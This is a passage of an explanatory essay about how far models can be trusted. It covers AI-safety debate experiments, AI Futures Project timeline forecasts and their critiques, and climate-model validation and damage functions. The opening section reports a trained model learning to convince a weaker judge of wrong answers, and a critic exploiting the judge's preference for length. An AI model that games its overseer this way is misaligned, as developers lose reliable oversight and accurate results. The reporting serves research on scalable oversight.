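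In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, more capable debaters did not mislead judges more often. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters argue against each other, but that depends on neither side having an unfair advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such an advantage in debates about detective stories by rewriting its arguments in a style meant to exploit people's biases. Among 369 people, this moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. But Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller.

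None of these experiments trained a model against the judge. Also, in the model of Engels and colleagues, skill at evading supervision follows from general ability, but training could change it directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model as the reward and keeping this judge fixed throughout. Without a critic, the trained model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

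This result is encouraging for debate, but it depended on a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. The researchers could detect this exploitation because the mathematics problems had known answers. In a task without known answers, a developer might see only the rising reward.

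## A forecasting model used to judge a pause in AI training

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws requiring such a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days.

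Within two days, forecasters had estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress, using a computer model from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay would slow progress by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) studied the waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using what they call the project's most recent takeoff model. The table combines both sets of results.

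| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates of two to three days and 37 days are for different kinds of delay. The training delay happens once and postpones one model while research continues. The waiting period applies repeatedly, so its effects add up and are larger for later milestones. Lifland assumed that Anthropic would maintain the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. He assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. All his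 figures are medians of wide ranges.

The two posts are consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because both rely on the same model. They also don't settle whether the training delay was worthwhile. Anthropic's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if the delay postponed superintelligence by only two days. The estimates bear more directly on Amodei's earlier argument that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time.

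### How the model works

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its basic structure, which is a feedback loop:

1. The company has a certain amount of computing power and a certain number of human researchers, both of which change over time.
2. Its research makes AI software more efficient. The model multiplies this efficiency by the computing power used for training to get "effective compute", its main measure of progress.
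3. More effective compute makes AI systems better at coding and at "research taste", which means choosing good experiments and learning from them.
4. Better AI systems speed up research, which makes the software more efficient still.

The loop is limited because new ideas become harder to find and because experiments need computing power, which even a very fast coder can't supply. The project runs the simulation many times with different parameter values and reports the spread of results.

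Each run passes a series of milestones, including an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all of the company's researchers. Later milestones are AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task, and then superintelligence.

Until August 2026, the model let the company benefit from better software without first spending the time needed to train a new AI system. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model now simulates the training run explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets the project estimate the effects of policies that restrict computing power for AI development. This part of the model is the most relevant to a training delay, and it was less than four months old when Lifland used it.

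### Measured and judged inputs

The project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive combines the two. The project's favorite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The table shows the inputs chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters.

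| Input | Evidence | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 1.04 to 1.2 in a study by METR, a group that measures AI abilities; 4 on average in an Anthropic staff survey | 2 |
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | About 2 months in staff surveys, or 3.5 after correcting for one unusually strong model | 5 months |
| Uplift with an Automated Coder | No such system exists yet; the full model gives 32 | 20 |

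With these values, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows which judgments matter. If uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.04, the wait is 44 months, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Raising the final level from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Measuring today's uplift carefully would therefore improve this forecast far more than debating what counts as an Automated Coder.

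The project also extrapolates from AI company revenue and from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and each forecaster decides how to weight the methods. These extrapolations also mix measurements with judgments. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a median of five to seven times. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

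### A curve that always reaches infinity

The current model replaced a simpler one that the project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and the simpler model was meant to show that such an early date was plausible. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the equations and code behind the date of a "superhuman coder", a slightly more advanced milestone than the current model's Automated Coder.

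One of the project's two methods extended a trend METR had measured. METR timed people on software tasks and estimated the length of task each AI model could complete with 80% reliability. This length, called the time horizon, was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The project's forecasters then chose the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. One chose 1.5 months and another 10 years.

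About 40% of the probability went to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Time horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 30 minutes |
| 2nd | 4.1 months | 8.6 months | 1 hour |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 29.3 months | 256 hours |
| 20th | 0.6 months | 39.5 months | About 260,000 hours |
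| 50th | Less than a day | 44.8 months | About 280 trillion hours |

The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and for later dates the formula gives complex numbers. The 45 months doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI systems could initially manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, they would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve, those doublings would take 44 months, and the horizon would become infinite one month later.

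A Reddit user tried this in the project's own simulation by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. In the full simulation, the horizon could reach infinity in less than 45 months because the doubling time varied and AI could speed up research. The later median makes sense because other runs used ordinary exponential growth. In those runs, 36 more doublings at 4.5 months each add about 13 years, not counting any speedup from AI.

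A formula that fails eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts. But that requires evidence that the formula fits those years, and titotal found little. The project had given no range for the 10% figure, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

METR's 11 data points also could not determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, both closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

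| Story | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the faster recent rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
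| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

As with the basketball drops, a curve's close fit within the measured range is weak evidence that it will predict well outside that range, so the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster prefers.

titotal also ran the simulation backward. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the project's forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at only 3% to 30%. And the project's write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland explained that the fitted curve had informed those choices.

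### What the project corrected and defended

The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which traced the poor backward result largely to a bug in how the code calculated the speedup from AI between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. This was a verification error, but a comparison with an outside estimate exposed it. Fixing the bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. With Lifland's parameters, all the corrections together, including those from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

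The project agreed that many curves fit the data, but it defended faster-than-exponential growth and thought it should have given such growth more weight. Its main argument starts from the definition of the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI system that can reliably do every task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon, so if AI ever becomes that capable, the curve must reach infinity at some point. The project also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than it might seem, because long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do.

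This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually. It doesn't show that the bend began in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the forecast for 2027 depended on both.

The model that replaced it in December 2025 put the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027, when each was run with Lifland's median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth. About two of these five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, as if ideas never became harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Updated parameters added the last year, including 0.6 years because measured time horizons had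 grown more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the shift therefore came from the forecasters' changed assumptions, and the project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader objection was that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good match with data. People should look instead for plans that work under extreme uncertainty, an idea that policy analysts have developed into formal methods.

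The project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, is a large investment that pays off over decades. Ignoring advanced AI when deciding whether to go amounts to assuming that it is far away, while refusing all long commitments amounts to assuming that it may be near. The project considers "vibes" the realistic alternative to a model, and thinks vibes plus modeling is better than vibes alone.

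The defense is strongest as an argument for writing assumptions down. titotal could find the bug and the unexplained 10% only because the project had published its code and methods, and nobody can check an intuition that way. But being open to criticism doesn't make a forecast accurate, and detailed graphs can persuade readers to trust a number more than its makers do. Forecasting records can help show whether a model improves on intuition.

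In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. The new model gave later dates, and he mostly went with the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. By November 2026, he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, his intuition was closer than the model's dates.

### Forecasts that events have tested

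Most of the predicted dates are still ahead, so the main predictions can't be scored yet, whereas climate scientists can compare decades-old projections with the temperatures that followed. But some of the earliest dates have passed. The two fastest curves in titotal's table put a superhuman coder in mid-2026 if a horizon of 1.5 months is enough. Those forecasts were too early, because in August 2026 the project still expected even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, to come later.

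The scenario itself made many smaller predictions. In August 2026 the project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The scenario described coding automation in early 2026 well, but it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, and it overestimated how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The project was grading its own work, and it had also revised some of its estimates of the starting point.

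A November estimate from METR provided a clearer test. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used these figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a factor that high by November at under 4%. The estimate was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

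A 4% event happens one time in 25, so this result doesn't refute the model. But if a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 in the rival's favor. The uncertainty in METR's figure weakens this evidence against the model. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

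The project's forecasts moved a long way in both directions over these 19 months.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder | 50% chance before 2029 |
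| November 2026, all the post's forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

If the newest forecast is right, the original model, even with its bug, was closer than the version that replaced it. The bug would still be a mistake, because the original's errors would only have happened to offset something that both versions missed.

Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. In the meantime, they kept the model and selected the simulated runs that matched METR's new estimate of 1.7. These runs put the Superhuman AI Researcher at a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they also had to match a factor of 1.2 for May 2026. Selecting runs this way calibrates the model to METR's estimate, so their agreement with that estimate can't also count as a success for the model.

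### Can the model still compare policies?

A model with unreliable dates may still be useful for judging a pause, because it estimates the pause's effect as the difference between two simulated dates, one with the pause and one without. If both dates for superintelligence are a year too late, the error cancels out.

A simple calculation shows which errors would not cancel. Suppose that a new AI model would make research twice as fast as the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers keep using the old model and do work that would have taken 7 days with the new one. The wait therefore costs 7 days. In general:

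cost of a wait = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. If each generation doubles the speed of research, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 42 days. If each makes research only 10% faster, the delay would be about 8 days. Even if all research stopped during every wait, the delay would be 84 days.

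The size of the delay therefore depends on how much each new model speeds up research, and the November surprise was about AI's effect on research speed. An error in estimating that effect shifts the two simulated dates by different amounts, so comparing the dates doesn't cancel it, and the figures of 37 and 126 days could be well off.

The ranking of the two measures is more secure. A single six-week delay leaves researchers with the old model for 42 days, as do three 14-day waits. If every new model brings a similar speedup, the repeated wait has the larger effect once it covers more than three models, however large the speedup is. The training delay probably slows progress even less than this suggests, because the model trained in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discovered during the delay. This supports Lifland's judgment that the 14-day wait matters more for slowing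 progress, provided Anthropic keeps to it. But if rival companies don't wait, either measure may do little to delay the first dangerous system.

Anthropic's experiment could supply the missing measurement. Its researchers will use the old model during each 14-day wait and the new one afterward. Anthropic could assign similar research tasks in both periods and compare how quickly people finish them, ideally with the outside evaluators it has begun to embed in the company. Before each wait begins, the AI Futures Project could publish the ratio its model predicts.

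## Climate models

Forecasters of AI progress have only a short record of predictions to check. Climate modelers have published forecasts since about 1970, and governments have used their models to justify expensive policies. They have therefore had decades to argue about how to show that a model of a system nobody can run twice deserves trust. In 1994, a historian of science, a philosopher and a hydrologist argued that nobody can prove such a model correct, and that scientists should stop using words that suggest otherwise.

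### The argument against "verified" models

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is mostly about models of groundwater and rock. US agencies were using such models to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

Oreskes and colleagues use "verification" to mean proving that a model is true, whereas engineers use it to mean checking a model's mathematics and code. They accept that programmers can compare a program with an exact formula, but they would call this benchmarking. They add that a match between the two "entails nothing about the correspondence of either one to material reality". The match between the simulated developers and their formula is an example of such a match.

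Oreskes and colleagues make an argument in three parts, and they illustrate two of them with a promise to stay home and work on the paper if it rains. Suppose it rains and the author is out because her mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it left out a circumstance that mattered. Models of nature always leave things out too, which Oreskes and colleagues express by calling natural systems open. When a prediction fails, it is often hard to tell whether the main idea or a side assumption was wrong. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus's theory, which implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers saw no shift, and many rejected the theory, but the mistake was in their assumption that the stars were fairly near.

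Different models can produce the same output, so a match with the data cannot show which of them is right. Two errors in one model can also cancel out unnoticed.

The third part concerns successful predictions. Suppose an author stays home to work on her paper whenever it rains. A visitor who finds her at home working on it might conclude that it is raining, but she may have decided to do the same on a sunny day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and Oreskes and colleagues think modelers make it whenever they treat a correct prediction as proof of the model.

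Oreskes and colleagues also cited practical evidence. Hydrologists had checked the predictions of five earlier groundwater studies and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some models had fitted past data well but misrepresented the system. In other cases, the system had changed in ways the modelers had not expected. Oreskes and colleagues also doubted the usual out-of-sample test. In their experience, the data held back for the test usually disagreed with the model, and the modelers then adjusted the model to fit, which turned the test into more calibration.

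They conclude that observations can support a model only by degrees, and that more varied observations give more support. They see models mainly as guides to further research, for example through sensitivity analysis. Their argument is strongest against agencies that promised a great deal, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which defined a validated model as a good representation of the actual processes in a real system. It is weaker against the National Research Council's later standard, which requires only a stated accuracy under stated conditions.

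### Severe tests and particular purposes

No number of successful predictions can prove any scientific theory, but some successes are much better evidence than others. Curry (2011), in *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?*, quotes the philosopher Joel Katzav on Karl Popper's idea of a severe test, which is roughly a test that a theory would be expected to fail, given what people already know.

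Passing a test is stronger evidence for a model when a bad model would probably fail it. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by 18 when a bad model has a 5% chance of passing, but by only about 1.1 when a bad model has an 80% chance. Similarly, the visitor's conclusion about the rain is reasonable if the author hardly ever stays home on dry days. Oreskes and colleagues could accept this, since they agree that evidence comes in degrees.

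In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) disagrees with them about what the evidence supports. Nearly every model contains simplifications that its makers know are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is true, or even probably true. People who believe they have confirmed a model may also trust results that nobody has tested. In an earlier talk, *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), she called a common problem of this kind "confidence creep".

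Her alternative is to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. A model is adequate if people who use it for that purpose, in a specified way and in specified circumstances, are very likely to succeed. One of her examples is a model that US forecasters would use to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level at particular places within 48 hours. Its adequacy depends on the forecasters, their methods and their power supply as well as the equations.

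Researchers can test the hurricane model directly by comparing many forecasts with measured sea levels. For other purposes, they have to rely on indirect evidence. Parker describes a study of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where planners wanted to compare water policies up to the year 2100. The modelers checked whether their model put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which damage begins. They also asked experts whether it responded plausibly to changes in the dikes, and made sure it ran fast enough to compare many policies. Parker notes that the modelers did not explain why these checks together were enough.

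Oreskes and colleagues had already raised an objection to this approach. If a model's purpose is to show that a waste site complies with the regulations, calling the model adequate does not show that the regulations are adequate. Wallis (2026) uses a case from research on microbes to raise another objection, that judging data by their purpose may not work well when some people produce the data and others use them. Models can have the same problem. A researcher may build a regulation game to explore incentives, and an official who never spoke to that researcher may use it to set a fine.

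### From physics to whole climates

Climate models begin with physics that scientists established independently, such as the conservation of energy and the way gases absorb heat. These equations miss clouds and many other things that are smaller than the blocks into which a model divides the atmosphere, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas.

Easterbrook (2010), in *Verification and Validation of Earth System Models*, describes how modelers test the result. Much of the verification is automatic. The program must give the same answer on different arrangements of processors, and over long runs it must not create or destroy energy or mass. Validation requires judgment, and modelers usually begin with small pieces:

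- They give a single column of air measured conditions from its surroundings and see how the formulas for individual processes behave.
- They run the atmosphere alone, with fixed sea temperatures, and compare its average weather and variability with the real ones.
- They start the full model from an observed state and run it for one to five days. About 60 such runs are enough to compare two versions statistically.

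These tests partly answer the complaint that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If the simulated column of air gives wrong results when run by itself, the modelers know to look for the error in the part of the model that simulates it.

Modelers also check whether the complete model reproduces seasonal cycles, measured trends and past climates inferred from the geological record. In Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that a model is better supported when it fits several different variables. This seems right, because an error that happens to give the right temperature is unlikely to also give the right rainfall and sea ice.

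### Old forecasts compared with the temperatures that followed

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 forecasts of global surface temperature with five sets of temperature records. Fourteen of the forecasts came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three came from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Each comparison runs from the forecast's publication until 2017 or until the forecast ended. The main analysis leaves out a forecast from 2007 because ten years were too few to judge it.

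A forecast can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because its makers guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system, in watts per square meter. They calculated

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

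where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model forecast 0.6°C of warming because its makers expected forcing to rise by 1.2, but forcing rose by 0.8 and the world warmed by 0.4°C. The forecast was 50% too high, yet the implied response is 1.85°C in both the model and the world, so the fault was in the guess about emissions.

Hausfather and colleagues counted a forecast as consistent if the difference from observations was within the 95% margin of error. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent, four were too warm and three too cool. On the implied response, 14 were consistent. Combining the two lists gives this breakdown:

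| | Response to forcing consistent | Response to forcing not consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature consistent | 9 | 1 |
| Temperature not consistent | 5 | 2 |

Five forecasts got the temperature wrong but had a response to forcing that was consistent with observations. The best known is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated the warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. Critics have used the forecast to argue that climate models exaggerate warming, but dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model itself was roughly 20% too sensitive, which is within the margin of error.

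Only J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 forecast got the temperature right but the response wrong, and its temperature score was nearly the best of all 17. Several models of that time assumed that the air warms as soon as carbon dioxide rises, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the models too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors offset each other. Oreskes and colleagues had warned about this kind of cancellation, and the second measure can expose it.

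The forecasts made in the 1970s were more severe tests than the later ones. Scientists then thought that the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have missed the warming. By the 1990s, extending the trend would have worked fairly well. Five of the 17 forecasts are scenarios from two of Hansen's papers, so the 17 are not all separate tests. Wide error margins also make it easier for a forecast to be consistent with observations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change, the response score for the IPCC's 2001 forecast could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

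RealClimate's *climate model projections compared to observations*, a page maintained by climate scientists, extends the comparison to newer models and to satellite measurements higher in the atmosphere. A model that predicts average surface temperature well may still be wrong about conditions higher in the atmosphere or rainfall in a particular region.

### Tuning and shared code

Forecasts are valuable partly because the other main test, reproducing the past, is weaker than it looks. Hausfather and colleagues note that modelers do not always keep simulations of past climates separate from tuning, in which they adjust the formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. In 2020, for example, Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described lowering the climate sensitivity of a German model to better match the warming in the instrumental record. Because they tuned the model to that record,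 the match can't count as a successful test, but other data, such as evidence from the ice ages, can still test the model.

A simple calculation shows how large the errors can be in a model that fits the past well. Warming is roughly the model's sensitivity multiplied by the total forcing. Greenhouse gases add to the forcing, while aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel, reduce it by an uncertain amount. The numbers in this example are invented.

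| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.0 | −1.75 |
| Sensitivity (°C per unit of forcing) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 5.0 and the aerosols disappear | 2.5°C | 4.0°C |

Past warming cannot distinguish the two models, but their forecasts differ by 1.5°C. In 2007, Jeffrey Kiehl found a similar pattern in real models, where the more sensitive ones tended to use weaker total forcing.

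Modelers often average an ensemble of many models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. By 2007, one ensemble had received 24 models from 17 groups in 12 countries. But modeling centers borrow code from one another and build new models from old ones. Reto Knutti and colleagues traced these relationships and concluded in 2013 that the newest models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation. They argued that this interdependence mostly goes unnoticed and makes agreement within an ensemble harder to interpret.

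If the errors of every pair among *n* models have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. A correlation of just 0.09 would reduce 24 models to about eight. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler, using a different method, estimated in 2011 that the 24 models were worth between 7.5 and 9 independent ones.

Shared parts are not always a weakness in climate models. It is good for all of them to share conservation of energy, but not an untested formula for clouds. Lloyd's *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* argues that agreement between models can support them when they repeatedly make a successful prediction and their varied assumptions have independent support.

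### The models that ran too hot

Climate sensitivity usually means the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. For decades, most estimates lay between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Around 2019, modeling centers began releasing results for a new ensemble, CMIP6, and Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that 10 of the first 27 models had sensitivities above 4.5°C. Changes in how the models simulated clouds were a main cause.

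The usual checks had found no problem with these models. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they had sophisticated physics and did well on a range of performance measures, and their developers thought they were at least as good as earlier models. Under the usual practice of "model democracy", which gives every model equal weight, they would have substantially raised the estimates of future warming.

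Researchers identified the problem by comparing the models with evidence from outside the ensemble. Many of the most sensitive models simulated more warming in recent decades than was observed. One also simulated a much colder last ice age than the geological evidence indicates. In 2021, the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity.

Scientists then gave some of the models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them for some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* presents this as an example of judging models by their adequacy for a purpose. A model that is too sensitive may still be useful for studying how storms change at a given level of warming.

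### Damage functions

To decide how much to spend on reducing emissions, governments also need to know how much harm a warmer climate would do. Economists estimate this with integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. A damage function connects the two by converting degrees of warming into lost income. The damage function is much more like a model of AI oversight than the physics is, because it depends on how people and institutions respond to conditions they have never experienced.

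In 2013, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that modelers had made up the damage functions with no basis in theory or data, and that the precision of the results was an illusion. The table compares two formulas that the economist Martin Weitzman discussed. The first follows William Nordhaus's long-used DICE model. The second adds one steeper term, which Weitzman chose so that half of all income would be lost at 6°C of warming.

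| Warming | Income lost, DICE-style curve | Income lost, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The damage curves are almost identical below 2°C of warming, and the world has not yet warmed by that much, so even perfect measurements of past damage could not show which curve is right. Similarly, METR's 11 data points could not show which forecast of AI progress was right.

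Modelers replied that Pindyck was asking for the wrong thing. In 2017, John Weyant argued that integrated assessment models are most useful for comparing policies and understanding how parts of the problem interact. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock pointed out that US agencies must put some value on climate damage when they write regulations, and called for better research on damage functions. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly. The modelers are right that officials can't avoid using a number, even if only an implicit one. But their reply supports Pindyck's demand for evidence, because many comparisons between policies also depend on the damage function. For example, a very strict policy may look wasteful under the first damage curve but worth its cost under the second.

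### One country's data

Economists have since tried to estimate damage functions from data. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published one such study in *Nature*. They used records of weather and economic growth from an average of about 20 regions per country. They estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19% by mid-century, compared with a world without it. With high emissions, they put the loss by 2100 at about 62%, roughly three times earlier estimates. The US government and the World Bank used the study in financial planning.

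In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) tested the result by removing one country at a time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing almost any country changed little, but removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%, and the loss by mid-century from 19% to 6%. In the study's data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and parts of it grew by more than 90% in 2010. In World Bank figures, the country's yearly growth stayed between −0.2% and 7.7% over 40 years.

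The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traced the jump in 2000 to a conversion of the earlier figures using the wrong kind of exchange rate. The researchers corrected the figures, removed growth rates that straddled two data sources, and added a term to control for trends unrelated to climate. After these changes, their mid-century estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, and removing Uzbekistan had less effect. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics, objected that the researchers had changed the method as well as the data, and told reporters that science doesn't work by changing an experiment "to get the answer you want". The researchers answered that each change responded to a criticism. Both points are fair, but a method chosen after the first answer is known needs to be tested on new data.

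A second critic, Schötz (2025), writing in *Matters Arising*, found a problem that correcting the data for Uzbekistan would not solve. The part of each region's growth that the study's model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, but the study had treated the regions as independent. By the formula for ensembles, 20 regions with that correlation give an average only as precise as 1.5 independent regions would. After Schötz allowed for the correlation, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant. The study had found that damages under high and low emissions would clearly differ from 2049 on, but the corrected margins of error still overlapped in 2100.

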